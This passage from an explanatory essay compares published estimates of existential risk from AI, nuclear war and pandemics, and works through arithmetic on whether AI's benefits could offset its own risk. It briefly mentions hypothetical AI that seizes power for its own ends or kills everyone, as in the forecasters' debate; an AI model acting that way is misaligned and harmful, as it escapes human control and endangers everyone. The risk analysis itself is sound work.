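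The bound covers asteroids, volcanoes and natural causes that nobody has thought of, but not dangers that our ancestors never faced. Survival is much weaker evidence about newer hazards. By the 10% test, surviving 81 years with nuclear weapons counts against yearly extinction risks above about 3%, while surviving four years with modern chatbots counts only against yearly risks above about 44%.

### Estimates from 2008 to 2026

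Aird (2020) collected many early estimates in a database, including the median answers from a 2008 conference on global catastrophes and most of the figures in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 80 experts spent several months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the results for AI. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a much higher figure, saying he personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*).

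| Who and when | Outcome | Period | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 3% | – | – | – |
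| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | To 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 9.05% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | To 2100 | 12% | – | – | – |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Next ten years | Over 10% | – | – | – |

Ord also put unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30, others such as nanotechnology and permanent dystopia at 1 in 50, and climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each. He put natural pandemics and supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 each, and asteroids at 1 in a million.

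In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* reported that nuclear war and the malicious use of AI each carry a "non-zero" risk of extinction this century. This led to headlines such as Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026). According to Anderson, the commission's figures for AI, 0.4% and 3%, come from the 2022 tournament and are not new estimates.

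The commission forecast years of healthy life lost by 2100. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), gives about 10.4 billion for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. The nuclear forecast also includes about 133 million deaths. COVID-19 caused the loss of roughly 500 million years. According to the Chinese headline, AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity, but a total of lost years can't show that, because it combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. If everyone now alive has 40 years left on average, killing all 8 billion people would mean losing 320 billion years of life. A loss of 10.4 billion could mean a 3% chance of immediate extinction, or a certain disaster that kills 3% of people. The two forecasts also differ by only about 11%, probably much less than the uncertainty in either.

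### Why the estimates differ and do not add up

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe, and the definition can reverse the ranking of AI and nuclear war. The same superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. *Extinction of the human species* explains that extinction is much harder to cause because a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

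Ord's "existential catastrophe" also includes a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity never recovers, but it is narrower than the end of a civilisation. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* estimates that civilisations that keep nuclear weapons on high alert run a risk of about 0.1% to 1% a year, or 10% to 63% over a century. Ord's figure for nuclear war is 0.1% for the whole century. Both could be right if most civilisations that collapsed would later recover. The nuclear model also suggests the danger has fallen a good deal since the Cold War.

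Converting estimates to a common period can introduce a new mistake. If Hubinger's 10% applied to every decade until 2100, the total would be about 54%. But someone who expects the danger to come from the first superhuman systems may think that most of the risk falls within a few years. Compounding the 10% would be wrong for such a transition risk, because the figure for the century could be only slightly above the figure for the decade.

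Combining many opinions into one number is another problem. Aird's database lists a public forecast of extinction by 2100 whose median was 1% but whose mean was 8%, because a few people gave very high answers. Medians for separate risks also need not sum to the median for the total risk. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes sum to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave when the institute asked about extinction from any cause. They may have been allowing for causes that the tournament did not ask about, or the difference may come from adding medians.

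Ord's rows sum to 19%, or combine to 17.8% if the risks are independent, but his total is 16.7%. The lower total roughly fits his view that most existential risks are positively correlated, although his rounding could also explain it. He wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird finds even this range surprisingly precise and can't tell what "unaligned AI" covers. It might mean only systems that seize power for their own ends, or it might include AI that obeys a tyrant or destabilises nuclear strategy.

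This ambiguity makes it risky to combine rows from different sources. According to the Chinese account, the Lancet commission considered only one way AI could cause extinction, through a biological weapon. Adding the commission's AI risk to Ord's figure for engineered pandemics would therefore count some of the same attacks twice.

Agreement between estimates doesn't prove much either. Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose figure matches Ord's, said, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

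The forecasters in the tournament disagreed mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether it would have any practical way to kill everyone. Sceptics argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people in remote places. Others replied that an AI might have many methods, including pathogens, and would need to succeed only once. In a later survey, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or transform the economy as profoundly. Under that assumption, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. AI has advanced so much since 2022 that these conditional answers are probably a better guide to what the same people would think now than their original forecasts.

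### Risk factors

AI could also raise total risk by making other hazards worse, as a war between great powers could. Ord calls anything that does this a risk factor. In an interview that Aird quotes, Ord guessed that existential risk over a century would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower without climate change. He put the chance that climate change itself causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. The rest of the reduction would come from countries having fewer reasons to quarrel and more effort to spare for other dangers. He attributed a tenth of all existential risk, or about 1.7 percentage points, to great-power war.

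Those 1.7 points are already in the table, mostly in the rows for other hazards, so adding them again would inflate the total. The same points can also be counted under two risk factors. Suppose an army used AI to design a pathogen and released it in a war that escalated out of control. If either the war or the AI had been absent, the catastrophe might not have happened, so its full risk would be attributed to each factor.

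The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) treats AI largely as something that changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing risks. The federation reached this conclusion after 18 months of roundtables on AI's effects on nuclear weapons, biology, cyberattacks and the military. Faster weapons, for example, leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a cyberattack on a nuclear command system could turn a cyber emergency into a nuclear one.

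The article gives no probabilities, though, and its title could suggest to readers that AI matters only through older hazards. Ord's figures put the risk from those hazards at about 7.4%, and the total including AI's own risk at 16.7%. If AI posed no danger of its own, it would have to more than double the risk from older hazards to produce the same total. That is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that AI makes existing dangers worse.

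### How AI could make other catastrophes less likely

Speed and scale can help defenders as well. *Global health preparedness for biosecurity threats*, a review of new technologies, finds that AI can help health officials predict outbreaks, track them in real time and decide what to do. If cases double every four days, officials who notice an outbreak 12 days sooner face an eighth as many cases. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes models that can design antibodies against influenza, which could lead to treatments. Early detection and quick treatment work whether a pathogen comes from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist.

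The same model that designs an antibody could help someone make a virus bind better to human cells. Models can also increasingly predict which hosts a virus will infect and what its mutations will do, which used to require experiments on animals. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI doubles the yearly chance that someone releases a dangerous engineered pathogen, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Suppose also that better defences cut the chance of a release becoming a global catastrophe from 10% to 4%. The yearly risk of catastrophe then falls from 10 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000. If the defences cut the chance only to 6%, the yearly risk instead rises to 12 in 100,000. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and an attacker may be able to use a new model long before a health service has bought one.

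The answer may also depend on how severe an outcome is being considered. The superforecasters thought natural pathogens slightly more likely than engineered ones to kill a tenth of humanity (1% against 0.8%). If AI ended natural pandemics but doubled the risk from engineered ones, the combined risk would still fall. For existential catastrophe, Ord thought engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones. On his estimates, ending natural pandemics would not offset even a 1% relative increase in the engineered risk, so AI would have to help against deliberate attacks to lower the total much.

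The case for AI reducing war is more speculative, but AI could address some real dangers. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* attributes part of the nuclear risk to older-generation early warning systems and to plans to launch as soon as they report an attack. In 1983 a Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. AI that compared data from many sensors could make such errors rarer. It could also help inspectors check satellite images for hidden weapons, which would make arms treaties easier to trust. On Ord's figures, if AI halved the contribution of great-power war, existential risk would fall by about 0.8 percentage points, eight times the direct risk he gave for nuclear war.

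AI could also make nuclear war more likely. Petrov helped by doubting his warning system, but an officer with a much better system might trust it even when it was wrong. AI that could find submarines might make a government fear it would soon lose its ability to retaliate, and tempt it to strike first. These harmful effects seem about as plausible as the beneficial ones, and no one has measured either.

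AI could make other dangers less severe too. Cheaper clean energy would reduce climate change and the tensions that come with it. Some forecasters in the tournament expected AI to help with AI safety, which would lower the largest risk in Ord's table. Better asteroid detection would hardly change the total risk, because the risk from asteroids is already about one in a million.

### A portfolio from Ord's figures

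One can treat the hazards as a portfolio and ask how the total changes when AI joins it. Ord's total of 1 in 6 means a 5-in-6 chance of escaping every existential catastrophe by 2120. If the risks are independent, this is the 9-in-10 chance of escaping one from AI multiplied by the chance of escaping all the others. The other risks are therefore

1 − (5/6)/(9/10) = 7.4%.

If AI halves the other risks, they fall to 3.7%, and the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.963, or 13.3%. If it raises them by half, the total is 20%. Both totals are well above the 7.4% that humanity would face without AI. Even if AI removed every other risk, the total would be 10%.

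To find the AI risk at which the benefits exactly make up for the danger, write *n* for the other risks without AI, *s* for the share of them that AI removes, and *a* for AI's own risk. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − *n* without AI and (1 − *a*)(1 − (1 − *s*)*n*) with it. These are equal when

*a* = 1 − (1 − *n*)/(1 − (1 − *s*)*n*).

With Ord's figures, AI that removes half of the other risks breaks even if its own risk is 3.8%, and AI that removes all of them breaks even at 7.4%. When the risks are small, the formula is close to *s* × *n*, so AI can add about as much risk as it removes without raising the total.

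Ord's central estimates imply that AI raises total existential risk even if it halves every other risk, but he warns that each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, so AI might instead lower the total. If AI's own risk were 3.3% instead of 10%, and it halved the others, the total would be 6.9%, slightly lower than without AI. If AI's risk were 10% but the other risks were three times as high, the total would be 22% without AI and 20% with AI halving the others.

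The calculation also assumes that 7.4% is the risk in a world without AI. Ord was estimating risks in the actual world, where he expected AI to develop, so his figure for engineered pandemics may already include some effect of AI helping attackers or defenders. If so, the risk without AI could be higher or lower than 7.4%.

Measuring risk over a longer period favors AI if its danger comes only once. At 7.4% a century, the other risks add up to 14.3% over two centuries. An AI that carried a single 10% risk and then permanently removed the others would lower the total risk over that time. If it only halved them, lowering the total would take three centuries. Both results depend on the protection lasting, and Thorstad and his critics disagree about whether it would. Like the rest of this calculation, they leave out deaths from disease and old age, which Bostrom counts.

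### The same calculation with the tournament's figures

The superforecasters' estimates of extinction are far lower than Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe. They put the total risk at 1% and the risk from AI at 0.38%, which leaves 0.62% for everything else. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, their estimates leave about 7.1% for everything other than AI. This is close to Ord's 7.4%, but AI makes up a much smaller share of their total than of his.

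| | Ord, existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Superforecasters, over 10% of people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own risk | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Other risks, without AI | 7.4% | 0.62% | 7.1% |
| Total if AI doesn't affect the others | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |
| Total if AI halves the others | 13.3% | 0.69% | 5.6% |
| Total if AI raises the others by half | 20% | 1.31% | 12.5% |
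| Break-even AI risk if it halves the others | 3.8% | 0.31% | 3.7% |
| Break-even AI risk if it removes the others | 7.4% | 0.62% | 7.1% |
| Share of the others AI must remove to break even | Impossible | 61% | 29% |

An AI that halved the other risks would lower the total risk in the last column from 7.1% to 5.6%, but it would raise the risk of extinction in the middle column from 0.62% to 0.69%. A person who accepted both sets of forecasts would have to decide how much the risk of smaller catastrophes must fall to justify a slightly higher risk of extinction.

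Whether AI lowers total risk depends more on how its own risk compares with the other risks than on how high the estimates are. Ord's total is about 17 times the superforecasters' total for extinction, but under both sets of estimates, halving the other risks would not offset the risk from AI. The size of the estimates matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

The middle column is also the least reliable. The 0.62% is one median minus another, and the non-AI hazards that the superforecasters estimated separately add up to only about 0.09%. If those are the only other risks, AI at 0.38% raises the risk of extinction even if it eliminates all of them. The claim that AI could offset its own risk by removing 61% of the rest therefore depends on about half a percentage point of risk that has no named cause.

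With higher estimates of AI risk, such details no longer change the result. The AI experts' 3% for AI is more than the superforecasters' total for every cause of extinction, so if we combine the two groups' figures, no benefit from AI could make up for its risk this century. With Hubinger's figure, AI would have to remove more than ten percentage points of other risk within ten years to make up for its own. But Ord's 7.4% for other risks, spread evenly over the century, comes to less than one point a decade.

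### Evidence that would narrow the range

The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would help show whose long-term forecasts to trust, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions with what had happened by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well. So far, then, short-term accuracy gives no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or the reverse.

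One result from the tournament gives slight support to lower estimates. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another. Their skill at predicting each other's forecasts may therefore not carry over to predicting what AI will do.

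For misuse, researchers can build estimates from parts they can check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts with attackers who use little or no AI. It estimates how many there are, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much damage they do. Experts then estimate how much a model with a given test score would change each number. If an estimate implied that AI had multiplied the damage from cyberattacks by ten, but yearly losses had hardly changed, the analysts would know that something was wrong.

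Murray and colleagues admit that there is little data yet on harm that AI has caused. They mention biological weapons as an exception, because the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit, though a loose one for rare events. By the test that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used on fossils, twenty years without a given kind of attack would count only against yearly risks above about 11%. Failed attempts and small outbreaks happen more often than catastrophes, so careful records of them would show a change in risk sooner.

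Researchers would need to study defenders as closely as attackers. They could measure how much AI helps some volunteers detect and contain an attack, as well as how much it helps others plan one. For war, governments could test whether AI reduces false alarms in recorded warning data and whether officers still catch the remaining errors. Such trials would help estimate *s*, the share of other risk that AI removes and currently the least studied number in the calculation, but they would provide much less evidence about loss of control.

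Each forecaster in a new tournament could also estimate the risk from every hazard, and the total risk, both with and without advanced AI. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, but not how likely nuclear war or a pandemic would be if AI development stopped. With both sets of estimates, readers could see whether people who fear AI also expect it to worsen other dangers, and whether people who welcome it expect its benefits to offset its own risk.
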